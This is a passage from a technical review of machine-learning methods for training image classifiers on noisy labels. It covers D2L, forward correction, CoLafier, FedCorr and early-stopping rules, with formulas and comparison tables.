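$$y^* = \alpha_i\, y + (1-\alpha_i)\,\hat{y}, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{LID}_i}{\min_{j<i}\mathrm{LID}_j}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the label in the dataset, $\hat{y}$ is the class the network currently predicts, and $T$ is the total number of epochs. The last fraction compares the current LID with the lowest earlier value.

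Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", the network still predicts "cat", and $\alpha$ is 0.72. The target is then 72% dog and 28% cat. If the network already predicts "dog", the target doesn't change. So D2L changes the target only where the network disagrees with the label. This affects wrong labels that the network has not yet memorized, but also correct labels on pictures that it still gets wrong. D2L can't correct wrong labels that the network has already memorized, so detecting the turning point late could make it much less useful.

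The next table gives $\alpha$ at three points in a run of 120 epochs, the length that Ma and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | $\alpha$ if LID equals its earlier minimum | $\alpha$ if LID is 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Training time lowers $\alpha$, and with it the trust placed in the labels, more than LID does. A 20% rise in LID lowers $\alpha$ by 0.05 to 0.07, while training from epoch 40 to epoch 120 lowers it by 0.35 even if LID stays at its minimum. LID would have to reach three times its minimum to bring $\alpha$ down to 0.37 at epoch 40.

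LID still matters, though. When the label and prediction disagree, the target gives more weight to the prediction once $\alpha$ drops below 0.5, which happens at epoch 84 if LID equals its minimum and at epoch 70 if it is 20% higher. Before then, the target for the mislabelled cat still gives more weight to "dog", so a network that fitted its targets exactly would come to predict "dog". The blend can slow memorization at this stage, but training still pushes the network towards the wrong label.

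LID also determines when the blending begins. With LID at its minimum, $\alpha$ starts at 0.92 if the turning point is detected at epoch 10 and at 0.61 if it is detected at epoch 60. Once blending has begun, runs with the same LID ratio follow the same schedule regardless of when it began. Setting the starting epoch may therefore be the more important contribution of the dimension estimate.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, could separate these effects. One version would keep the flag and the return to earlier weights but set the LID ratio to 1, so that $\alpha$ is $e^{-i/T}$. If it did as well as D2L, the size of the rise in LID would not matter. Another version would keep the full formula but start the blending at an epoch fixed in advance, still going back one epoch first. If that did as well as D2L across datasets and noise rates, detecting the turning point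 would be unnecessary. A third would hold $i/T$ constant, so that only LID changes $\alpha$.

D2L is insensitive to the number of neighbours and batches. This could mean that LID is a robust signal, or that the exact LID values have little influence on training.

### Forward correction and bootstrapping

Ma and colleagues compared D2L with ordinary training and with several existing methods for noisy labels. One was Forward correction, which needs the probability $M_{ij}$ that a picture of class $i$ receives the label $j$. If the network gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$, then the probability of seeing label $j$ is

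$$\tilde{p}_j = \sum_i p_i M_{ij}.$$

Forward correction computes the loss from these adjusted probabilities. Suppose the data have ten classes with 40% symmetric noise, and the network is certain that a picture labeled "dog" shows a cat. The adjusted probability of "dog" is about 0.044, which gives a loss of 3.1. If the network became certain of "dog", the loss would fall to 0.5. In ordinary training, it would fall from a very large value to zero. With forward correction, a wrong label therefore produces a smaller loss at first, and memorizing it reduces the loss by less.

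Bootstrapping also blends labels with the network's predictions, but it does so from the start of training and with a fixed weight. The hard version uses the predicted class, and the soft version uses the predicted probabilities. D2L is essentially hard bootstrapping with a delayed start, a return to earlier network weights and a changing $\alpha$. Hard bootstrapping is therefore the closest thing to an ablation in the 2018 paper, but it differs from D2L in all three ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the role of LID.

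Neither D2L nor bootstrapping needs the probabilities $M_{ij}$, which someone who has only noisy data must estimate.

### Results in 2018

The table gives mean test accuracy over five runs with 40% symmetric noise.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hard bootstrapping | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.46% | 69.49% | 94.90% | 98.49% |
| SVHN | 62.92% | 63.25% | 79.09% | 82.68% |
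| CIFAR-10 | 73.51% | 76.67% | 82.84% | 83.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.85% | 44.41% | 51.27% | 52.01% |

D2L did much better than ordinary training on every dataset. Its advantage over Forward correction was 3.6 points on both MNIST and SVHN, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. At 60% noise, the advantage stayed at about half a point on CIFAR-10 but grew to 12 points on MNIST and 18 on SVHN, where D2L reached 80.92% and Forward correction 62.57%.

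D2L beat its competitors at every noise rate tested from 20% upwards. Ma and colleagues write that it did so at every rate, but with no wrong labels, Forward correction was slightly ahead on MNIST (99.30% against 99.28%) and on CIFAR-10 (90.27% against 89.41%).

Networks trained with D2L on CIFAR-10 also had fewer pictures close to a boundary between classes, a sign of simpler boundaries. Ma and colleagues then plotted, in two dimensions, the networks' representations of 500 airplanes and 500 cats from a training set with 60% noise. With ordinary training, the correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures overlapped considerably. With D2L, the two classes were well separated, and the mislabelled pictures lay in scattered groups apart from the correctly labelled ones.

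Ma and colleagues count this isolation as a success. But if the network had ignored the wrong labels completely, the mislabelled cats should have been among the other cats. Their separation suggests that the wrong labels still affected where the network placed them, although a two-dimensional plot can distort distances.

### Mixed results in later comparisons

*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) used D2L as a baseline. It followed the 2018 setup with a ResNet-44 and found even larger gains from D2L in some settings. On SVHN with 60% noise, D2L reached 92.87% accuracy, compared with 38.29% for ordinary training and 82.16% for Forward correction.

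*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) reports less favourable results for D2L, even though Ma and Wang, who led the D2L paper, also worked on it. D2L again did very well on MNIST, reaching 98.49% accuracy at 40% noise against 69.56% for ordinary training. But on CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary training at every noise rate, both for symmetric noise and for noise between similar classes such as cats and dogs.

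The results for CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise therefore vary a great deal:

| Comparison | Network | Ordinary training | D2L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-44 | 63.84% | 86.68% | +22.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | 12 layers | 73.51% | 83.36% | +9.9 |
| *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* | 8 layers | 78.70% | 76.80% | −1.9 |

D2L helped most where ordinary training did worst. Three comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, but this pattern would make sense, because a method that limits memorization can help less when the network memorizes less. The third comparison used weight decay 50 times as strong as in 2018, which may have limited memorization by itself.

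In the same comparison, D2L scored 86.66% on CIFAR-10 with no added label noise, while ordinary training scored 89.26%. D2L is identical to ordinary training until it flags a turning point. Unless some other setting differed, D2L must have flagged one in at least some runs without any corrupted labels, and the blending then lowered accuracy. Ansuini and colleagues also saw dimension rise on clean CIFAR-10 labels with hardly any overfitting.

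*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) reports five runs of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 at each of four noise settings. D2L reached 86.12% test accuracy with 20% symmetric noise. With 50%, its accuracy varied widely between runs, averaging 67.39% with a standard deviation of 13.62 points. With 80%, it scored 10.02%, which is chance level. In all four settings, its test accuracy declined late in training, which D2L is meant to prevent.

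In the fourth setting, 40% pair-flip noise, D2L scored 85.57%, the second-best result of six methods. LID may have risen during training, although there is less reason to expect that with pair-flip noise. But D2L would also have started changing the labels if something unrelated to memorization had triggered its detection of a turning point. The published curves show accuracy, not LID, so we can't tell from them which happened.

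### When the network's predictions are a poor guide

Lee and colleagues also saw D2L fail badly on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, where it scored 9.51% against 34.97% for ordinary training. At 40% noise it was far ahead (63.61% against 45.08%). D2L may fail at the higher noise level because it trains the network on its own predictions. If most of these are wrong when the blending begins, the new targets reinforce the mistakes, and more strongly as $\alpha$ falls.

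The failed network still contained most of the information about the classes. Lee and colleagues kept its weights fixed and fitted a new classifier to the activations of its later layers, using the noisy labels but discarding pictures far from the rest of their labelled class. Accuracy rose from 9.51% to 40.57%. The failure was therefore largely in the final step from representation to class scores, which LID at the penultimate layer does not measure.

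In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced random label errors with the mistakes of weak classifiers. They trained three networks on a small part of the clean data, 5% of CIFAR-10 or 20% of CIFAR-100, and used the networks' predictions as labels for the remaining pictures. Between 32% and 38% of these labels were wrong, often in plausible ways, such as "dog" for a cat. The researchers then trained a DenseNet, another kind of deep convolutional network, on the resulting dataset.

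| Network that produced the labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, D2L | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 67.24% | 66.91% | 50.72% | 5.00% |
| ResNet | 62.26% | 59.10% | 50.68% | 23.71% |
| VGG | 68.77% | 57.97% | 51.08% | 40.97% |

D2L did worse than ordinary training in all six cases. Forward correction and bootstrapping never changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. A new network probably tends to misclassify the same pictures as the network that labelled them. If it also predicts the wrong label, blending that prediction with the label corrects nothing. This would explain why D2L didn't help, but not why it lowered accuracy so much on CIFAR-100.

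### Labels collected from the web

Clothing1M contains a million pictures from online shops in 14 classes, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and only about 62% of the labels are right. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* reports an accuracy of 69.47% for D2L on this dataset, compared with 68.80% for ordinary training, 69.84% for Forward correction and 71.02% for the paper's new loss function. Training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and lasted only 10 epochs, so there were few LID scores from which to identify a turning point.

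*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* tested D2L on the first 50 classes of WebVision, a larger collection of pictures from the web. D2L scored 62.68%, in the middle of the earlier methods tested, which all scored between 61% and 64%. The paper's own method, which uses cross-validation to pick out examples that are probably clean, reached 65.24%.

A year later, *DivideMix* (2020) repeated the 62.68% figure for D2L and reported 77.32% for a new method that treats the problem as semi-supervised learning, where some training examples have no labels. Better methods had also appeared for artificial noise. Luo and colleagues reached a 5.05% error rate on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, where they list D2L at 16.64%. They took the D2L figure from the 2018 paper and used a stronger network themselves, so the two error rates are not directly comparable. But the noise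 raised their network's error rate by only 1.3 points, compared with 6 points for D2L.

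## Using dimension to find mislabelled examples and unreliable data holders

A method could score each picture separately and reduce the weight only for labels that look wrong, whereas D2L applies one weight to every label. Scoring whole datasets can also help, since one hospital may label its scans more carefully than another.

These scores compare pictures or datasets with one another at the same stage of training, so they can work even if average LID never rises. Their success would therefore not show that a rise in LID marks the start of memorization.

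*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) scored individual examples in this way for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Its algorithm gives less weight to training examples whose LID is more typical of tampered data than of untampered data. CoLafier, by Zhang and colleagues, does something similar for deep networks.

### Giving the network the label as an input

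In an ordinary classifier, a picture of a cat labelled "dog" may have a typical LID until the classifier starts to memorize the wrong label. CoLafier therefore uses a network called LID-dis that receives both the picture and its label. LID-dis turns each into a vector, adds the two vectors, rescales the result and uses it to predict the label in the dataset.

The network could solve this task by copying the label it receives. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also pair each picture with a different label chosen at random, and train the network to predict the dataset's label from that pair too. Copying would give the wrong answer for the altered pair, so the network has to use the picture.

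They then calculate LID for each combined representation with the formula from the 2018 paper, using the other picture–label pairs in a batch of 128. On CIFAR-10, corrupted examples tended to have higher LID than clean ones, both with 50% symmetric noise and with 20% and 40% instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends on the picture. The evidence is a set of histograms, with no figures for how many wrong labels a given threshold would catch.

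Zhang and colleagues report this difference without deriving it, but one likely reason is that each wrong combination of true class and label is rare. Suppose half the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong, with symmetric noise. A cat labelled "cat" shares its batch with about six other cats labelled "cat", while a cat labelled "dog" shares its batch with fewer than one other cat labelled "dog" on average. To see the effect on LID, suppose that these companions lie at 0.3 of the distance to the 20th neighbour and that the other nearer neighbours lie at 0.95.

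| Companions with the same true class and label | Estimated LID |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 20.5 |

If this is the reason, the signal should be weaker when all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", each mislabelled cat has about five companions in a batch, and its LID would be about 3.0 with the same distances. The histograms do not cover this kind of noise. The signal should also weaken with 100 classes, because even correctly labelled pictures would have about one companion or none. Zhang and colleagues tested CoLafier only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N.

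### Keeping, reweighting or replacing a label

CoLafier trains LID-dis alongside LID-gen, an ordinary classifier that takes only the image as input. All the LID scores come from LID-dis. LID-gen produces candidate replacement labels and is the network people use after training.

After 15 epochs of ordinary training, CoLafier starts to weight the examples. It makes two randomly altered versions of each picture and calculates LID for both, paired with the current label. It converts each LID into a trust score between 0 and 1, with low LID giving high trust. If the two scores are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the example receives three weights:

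$$\text{clean}=\min(w_1,w_2),\qquad \text{hard}=|w_1-w_2|,\qquad \text{noisy}=1-\max(w_1,w_2).$$

The weights always add up to 1. With trust scores of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Each weight multiplies a different loss, so even a picture with a suspect label contributes to training. The clean weight applies to ordinary cross-entropy. The hard weight applies to a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, because a large difference between the two versions suggests that the picture lies near a boundary between classes. The noisy weight applies to CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another and mixes their labels in proportion. For LID-dis, the noisy weight also applies to a loss that penalizes predictions that change with the label the network receives.

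CoLafier assigns trust scores relative to the batch. At first, only the 5% of pictures with the lowest LID receive any clean weight, which is about six in a batch of 128. Over 30 epochs, CoLafier raises this cut-off until it reaches the highest LID in the batch. The schedule is fixed in advance, regardless of whether average LID is rising or falling.

To decide whether to replace a label, CoLafier compares the current label with the class that LID-gen predicts. It gives LID-dis the picture with each of them in turn and rescales the two LIDs, again so that low LID gives a high score. It then multiplies each score by

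$$\frac{2-\Delta}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total difference between the class probabilities predicted by the two networks. A score of 0.8 stays at 0.8 if the networks agree exactly, and falls to 0.6 if $\Delta$ is 0.5. CoLafier replaces the label only if the suggested class scores above 0.1 and above the current label in both versions of the picture, and LID-gen predicts the same class for both. Otherwise it keeps the current label.

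### Accuracy without a test of LID itself

The table compares CoLafier with ordinary training, DivideMix and DISC, an earlier method that selects and corrects individual examples.

| Noise | Ordinary training | DivideMix | DISC | CoLafier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 83.31% | 92.87% | 95.99% | 95.32% |
| 50% symmetric | 56.41% | 94.75% | 95.03% | 93.64% |
| 80% symmetric | 18.52% | 81.25% | 81.84% | 84.42% |
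| 40% between similar classes | 77.06% | 91.88% | 94.20% | 94.67% |
| 20% instance-dependent | 83.93% | 92.95% | 96.34% | 95.73% |
| 40% instance-dependent | 67.64% | 94.99% | 95.27% | 94.66% |
| 60% instance-dependent | 43.83% | 89.30% | 91.15% | 92.45% |

CoLafier did much better than ordinary training throughout. It was slightly behind DISC at low and medium noise rates but ahead at the highest ones. It also led on the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, where about 40% are wrong, with 92.65% accuracy against 90.20%.

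Two choices in the evaluation may have affected the results. Zhang and colleagues ran DISC with settings meant for a medium noise rate, which may have lowered its accuracy at the highest rates. They also averaged the three best accuracies from each training run, so a method that memorized wrong labels late in training would still be scored on its earlier, better epochs.

They tested four reduced versions of CoLafier with 40% instance-dependent noise:

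| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CoLafier | 94.66% |
| Without the hard loss | 93.56% |
| Without the noisy loss | 91.36% |
| Without either of these losses | 91.06% |
| Without two altered versions of each picture | 84.31% |

Performance fell by more than 10 points when the method used only one version of each picture, which may mean that a single LID score is unreliable. But every reduced version of the method still used LID, rather than another score, to set the weights and update the labels, so the ablations do not show how much LID itself contributes.

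### A score for each data holder

In *federated learning*, many data holders train one network without sharing their data. A server sends them the current network, each holder trains it further on its own examples, and the server averages the resulting weights. The server never sees the labels, so it cannot check them directly. In *FedCorr*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask each holder to send back an LID score along with its weights.

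To calculate its score, a holder runs its locally trained network on all its own examples. For each example, it takes the vector of predicted class probabilities and estimates LID from the 20 nearest vectors. The score is the average of these estimates over all the holder's examples. FedCorr measures dimension at the output, whereas Ma and colleagues measured it at the penultimate layer.

The neighbourhoods also differ. Xu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 holders, so each had about 500 pictures, or 50 per class. A picture's 20 nearest neighbours could then all belong to its own class, which is impossible for most pictures in a mixed batch of 128.

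Xu and colleagues expect predictions on clean data to form one tight cluster per class. Wrong labels should pull predictions away from each cluster in different directions, spreading them over more dimensions. Like the 2018 explanation, this argument does not apply easily to pair-flip noise.

### Adding up the scores and correcting the labels

FedCorr begins with several passes through the data holders (five on CIFAR-10), and each holder trains once per pass. After every pass, the server adds each holder's new LID score to that holder's total. It then fits two bell curves to the totals and assigns each holder to the curve that fits its total better. The server treats the group with the lower totals as clean and the other as noisy.

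Xu and colleagues sum each holder's scores across passes because single-pass scores become less reliable at separating clean holders from noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the two groups' single-pass scores were well separated after the second and third passes but began to overlap after the fourth. The totals stayed well separated and were more linearly related to each holder's noise level.

They suggest two reasons for the overlap. FedCorr corrects labels after each pass, so some noisy holders become cleaner, and the network may begin to overfit the wrong labels. Overfitting would make LID less useful just when memorization becomes a problem, perhaps because a network that has memorized a holder's labels predicts them all confidently, much as it would on clean data.

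Adding up the scores also discards the shape of the curve. A holder with scores of 6, 5 and 7 has the same total as one with 5, 6 and 7, although only the first sequence has a turning point. Holders that join late also have less time to accumulate a high total, so the server may wrongly classify noisy newcomers as clean.

The method uses LID only to identify noisy holders. Each noisy holder then fits two bell curves to the losses of its own examples and treats the high-loss group as probably mislabelled. The size of that group gives an estimate of the holder's noise level. On CIFAR-10, the holder replaces an example's label if the example is in the half of the group with the highest losses and the shared network gives some class a probability of at least 0.5.

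After the last pass, the server trains the network further using only holders with an estimated noise level below 10%. The network then relabels examples at the remaining holders, again only where its confidence is high enough. Finally, the server runs ordinary federated training with all the holders.

### How well FedCorr works

Xu and colleagues use plots to illustrate detection on CIFAR-10. About 60% of the data holders were noisy, and each of these had between 50% and 100% of its labels redrawn at random from all ten classes. The estimated noise level was exactly zero for most clean holders. At noisy holders, the loss-based step flagged few correct labels. Xu and colleagues give no error rate for the LID step.

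This was a fairly easy test because no holder was only slightly noisy. The clean holders had no wrong labels, while the noisy ones had roughly 45–90% wrong, counting redrawn labels that matched the true class as correct.

The next table gives the best test accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the images are divided evenly among the data holders and each noisy holder has the same range of noise. FedAvg is ordinary federated training. FedProx also discourages local networks from moving far from the shared one.

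| Average share of noisy holders | FedAvg | FedProx | FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.11% | 92.28% | 93.82% |
| 40% | 88.31% | 88.20% | 94.15% |
| 60% | 81.22% | 85.25% | 92.50% |
| 80% | 72.00% | 80.59% | 90.59% |

On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, the gain was smaller. FedCorr reached 72.55%, against 70.49% for FedAvg.

As with CoLafier, no ablation tests the method without LID. With 80% of holders noisy, leaving out label correction lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and leaving out the stage that trains on cleaner holders lowered it by 6.8. Both steps depend on finding the right holders, but a simpler score might have found them just as well. Accuracy fell most, by 17.9 points, without a scheduling rule that lets only one holder train at a time during the first stage.

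Later researchers still use FedCorr as a baseline, and *FedCova* (2026) calls it one of the most popular frameworks for noisy labels in federated learning. However, it is no longer among the best performers in published comparisons with newer methods. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) reports that its method is more accurate than FedCorr and the other baselines in nearly all settings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, criticize the amount of computation that FedCorr's repeated LID calculations require and the difficulty of deciding how long each stage should last.

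Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, report the worst results for FedCorr. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among ten holders and gave every holder 40% noise. FedCorr did worse than FedAvg in three of four settings. For example, with symmetric noise that followed the same pattern at every holder, FedCorr scored 35.83%, FedAvg 42.58%, and their own method 63.29%.

No holder in that experiment was clean, but the server would still have split the holders into two groups. The experiment shows that FedCorr depends on differences between holders, but not that LID fails to detect them. The results table also lists identical figures for five other methods under two kinds of symmetric noise, which may be a copying error.

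### Rare but correctly labelled data

A high LID can mean that an example is unusual, but a wrong label is only one possible reason. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes LID as a measure of "outlierness". A correctly labelled photograph of a rare cat breed could also be an outlier.

CoLafier could mistake correctly labelled pictures from rare classes for mislabelled ones, because its weights depend on how a picture's LID compares with the rest of its batch. If a class made up 1% of the data, a picture from it would appear with about one other picture from that class in a batch of 128, and could look as isolated as a mislabelled picture from a common class. Even in a dataset with no errors, some pictures in every batch have the highest LID and receive almost no clean weight. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so the experiments do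 not test rare classes.

The rule for replacing labels should be safer because it compares two labels for the same picture, and an unusual picture may have high LID with either. CoLafier would replace a correct label only if a wrong one scored better in both altered versions of the picture. That could still happen if both networks consistently mistook the rare breed for something more common.

The problem also affects whole datasets. In *FedNoRo*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) compare a cancer hospital with a general hospital. If most scans across all hospitals are healthy, the shared network will be worse at recognizing cancer, and the cancer hospital may look unreliable even if its labels are correct. They argue that any single average over a holder's examples, including FedCorr's average LID, can mislead in this way. Their method averages the loss separately for each class before comparing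 holders.

FedCorr did work despite some differences between holders. In one experiment, each holder had only a 30% chance of having any given CIFAR-10 class. When 60% of holders had noisy labels, FedCorr reached 81.57% accuracy and FedAvg reached 67.75%. But the ten classes were still equally common overall, and Xu and colleagues do not report how many clean holders the LID score misclassified.

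Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the problem more directly in *FedPCA*. They added visual noise to the pictures of a minority of holders, whose labels they kept correct, and gave wrong labels to some of the other holders. They then combined FedCorr with FedGA, a method designed to make a network work equally well on common and rare data. On brain scans, adding FedCorr reduced the influence of holders with wrong labels, but also that of holders with the rare, noisy pictures.

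They measured accuracy separately on ordinary and visually noisy test pictures. When 20% of data holders had mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, adding FedCorr lowered the worse of the two accuracies from 58.51% to 45.07%. When 10% of holders had mislabelled data, adding FedCorr lowered the worse accuracy from 47.97% to 22.74% on skin images but raised it from 75.41% to 75.91% on brain scans.

This is a reason for caution about FedCorr as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of LID. The combined method averages the networks from FedGA and FedCorr, and only FedGA deliberately gives extra influence to rare data. Averaging FedGA's network with one from almost any other method could reduce that influence, regardless of how the other method scored data holders.

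### Does LID add anything to the loss?

Small-loss selection is a simpler way to find wrong labels, which treats examples with a low loss as probably clean. If a network gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat and a 2% probability of being a dog, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the label is "cat" and 3.9 when it is "dog". Training already computes these losses, so selection adds little computation and doesn't require a search for neighbours.

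Small-loss selection works best after a network has learned the common patterns but before it has memorized the wrong labels. After memorization, mislabelled examples have low losses too. Rare classes are also a problem because, as Wen and colleagues point out, their pictures tend to have high losses even when correctly labelled. Using LID instead of loss may not solve this, because the same pictures may also have few close neighbours.

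The accuracy comparisons do not show whether dimension or loss is the better score for finding mislabelled examples. At 50% symmetric noise, CoLafier reached 93.64% and Co-teaching, in which two networks select small-loss examples for each other, reached 48.60%. DivideMix also separates examples by loss, but it reached 94.75%. Because Co-teaching and DivideMix use the same kind of signal, most of the 46-point gap between them must come from the rest of the training procedure.

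For data holders, the closest comparison is between FedCorr and FedNoRo, which finds noisy holders from their losses in each class. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Wen and colleagues, FedNoRo was 4 to 7 points ahead of FedCorr in all four settings. But all the holders in those experiments were equally noisy, so the results could not show which score was better at finding the noisy ones.

To test whether LID adds information beyond the loss, researchers could replace LID with the loss and change nothing else. In CoLafier, they would set the weights from each example's loss. In FedCorr, they would add up each holder's average loss over the passes. They could also check whether LID separates clean from corrupted examples that have about the same loss. Neither CoLafier nor FedCorr includes such a test, so it is not known whether LID adds anything.

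There is some evidence that a geometric measure other than dimension can distinguish holders with rare pictures from holders with wrong labels. For each holder, Wu and colleagues combined the average loss with a score for how far apart the network places different groups of pictures, based on distances between group centres. Holders with rare pictures had high losses and poorly separated groups, while holders with wrong labels had higher losses than the separation would suggest. Dropping the holders that this combination flagged raised FedGA's worse accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.51% to 71.24%, in the same setting where adding FedCorr had lowered it.

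## Whether and when stopping early helps

Early stopping is simpler than rewriting labels or reweighting examples, because we train as usual and keep the weights from an earlier epoch. D2L's rule, which flags the epoch when LID rises clearly above its recent values, could pick that epoch. This would help only if the rule picks an epoch near the one with the best test accuracy, and only if that best epoch comes well before the end of training. Some networks trained on noisy labels do not meet the second condition, though researchers often assume it holds.

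### Counting the predictions that change

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave. After each epoch $t$, they count the training pictures whose predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ has changed since the epoch before:

$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\big].$$

They average this count over the last $k$ epochs and keep the weights from its first minimum. Training ends when the average fails to reach a new low $p$ times in a row. Suppose $k=1$, $p=3$ and the counts are 9,000, 6,000, 4,000, 3,500, 3,900, 4,600 and 5,200. Training ends after the seventh count, and the rule returns the weights from the fourth.

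The rule does not use labels. Predictions settle while the network learns patterns that many pictures share. When it starts to fit wrong labels, the same weight changes also disturb its predictions for other pictures, and the count goes up. Yuan and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. After the epoch with the lowest test error, the network's predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training pictures were no longer consistent across eight epochs. Much later the count fell again, as the network settled on the assigned labels.

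Across a wide range of networks, datasets and noise rates, the weights that Label Wave chose had a test accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the best epoch.

| Setting | Best epoch | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 78.00% | 77.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 77.35% | 76.99% |
| CIFAR-10N (human errors) | 76.23% | 75.98% |
| CIFAR-100N (human errors) | 47.48% | 47.04% |
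| Clothing1M | 70.56% | 70.12% |
| News articles | 42.58% | 42.06% |

In two other settings, Label Wave's accuracy is slightly higher than the best epoch's (for example, 80.38% against 80.08%). That cannot happen if both figures come from the same runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may partly reflect differences between runs.

The usual alternative is to hold out some of the training data and stop when accuracy on it peaks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, this gave 80.29% test accuracy with 5% of the data held out and 77.38% with 30%, while Label Wave gave 81.61%. Much of the difference is probably because the held-out images aren't used for training. But when Yuan and colleagues computed validation accuracy and prediction changes on the same held-out images, prediction changes still ranked the epochs more accurately.

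No published test seems to compare Label Wave with the turning point in LID on the same runs. Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave only with held-out data. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) compared it with two sizes of validation set and two gradient-based rules, but not with any measure of dimension. D2L's accuracy cannot replace such a test, because D2L changes the labels after the turning point and its accuracy therefore does not measure how good the network was at that epoch.

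### Validation with wrong labels

Held-out data need not have clean labels. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, found that accuracy on a held-out set with the same kind of noise gives near-optimal stopping in many typical settings. Under symmetric noise, it is easy to see why. If a network has true accuracy $a$, the noise rate is $\rho$ and there are ten classes, its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

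$$(1-\rho)\,a + \frac{\rho}{9}\,(1-a).$$

Accuracy on the noisy held-out labels rises with true accuracy $a$ as long as the noise rate $\rho$ is below 90%. At 40% noise, a network with a true accuracy of 96.5% scores 58.1% on the noisy labels, and one with a true accuracy of 65.9% scores 41.1%. Both scores are far below the true accuracies, but they are in the right order. Memorizing the wrong training labels does not help on the held-out set, because the wrong labels there are on different pictures.

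The signal is weaker at 80% noise, where a ten-point drop in true accuracy lowers the noisy score by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.6 points at 40% noise. With 500 held-out pictures, the noisy score at 80% noise has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, although part of this error cancels in comparisons between epochs because the same pictures are used each time. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a bound on this sampling error and concludes that even a small noisy set is reliable for choosing between networks.

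*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports a much worse result from stopping when accuracy on 6,000 held-out MNIST images had not improved for five epochs. Test accuracy was up to 70 points lower than with the paper's own stopping criterion. The paper attributes this to the small validation set, but in later MNIST experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, 500 to 5,000 images with noisy labels were enough to come within four points of the best epoch at every noise rate up to 80%. The training loss or the five-epoch rule may have mattered more than the number of images.

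### A peak that finds the best epoch only at low noise

Baygorrea and Gomes tested another turning point that needs no labels. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate. For each training picture, they took the predicted probabilities $p$ and calculated their *statistical complexity*:

$$C(p) = S(p)\,D(p).$$

$S$ is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that its maximum is 1. $D$ is the squared distance from equal probabilities, scaled the same way. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly has $D=0$, and a network that is certain of one class has $S=0$, so complexity is zero in both cases. With ten classes, complexity is highest when one class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others share the rest equally. The average complexity over the training pictures usually rises and then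 falls, and the rule is to stop training at the peak.

The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch. The last column averages over pair-flip noise rates from 10% to 40%. Noisy validation used 1,000 images, and Label Wave used $k=1$ and $p=3$.

| Rule | Clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
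| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Noisy validation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

At 20% and 40% symmetric noise, the complexity peak is as good as the other two rules. At 60%, it loses 31 points, which is better than not stopping but far worse than the other two rules. At 80%, it loses 60 points, only about 6 fewer than not stopping at all. The average epochs at which each event happened explain the failure:

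| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Complexity peak | Half of wrong labels memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 18.2 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 31.8 | 23.2 |

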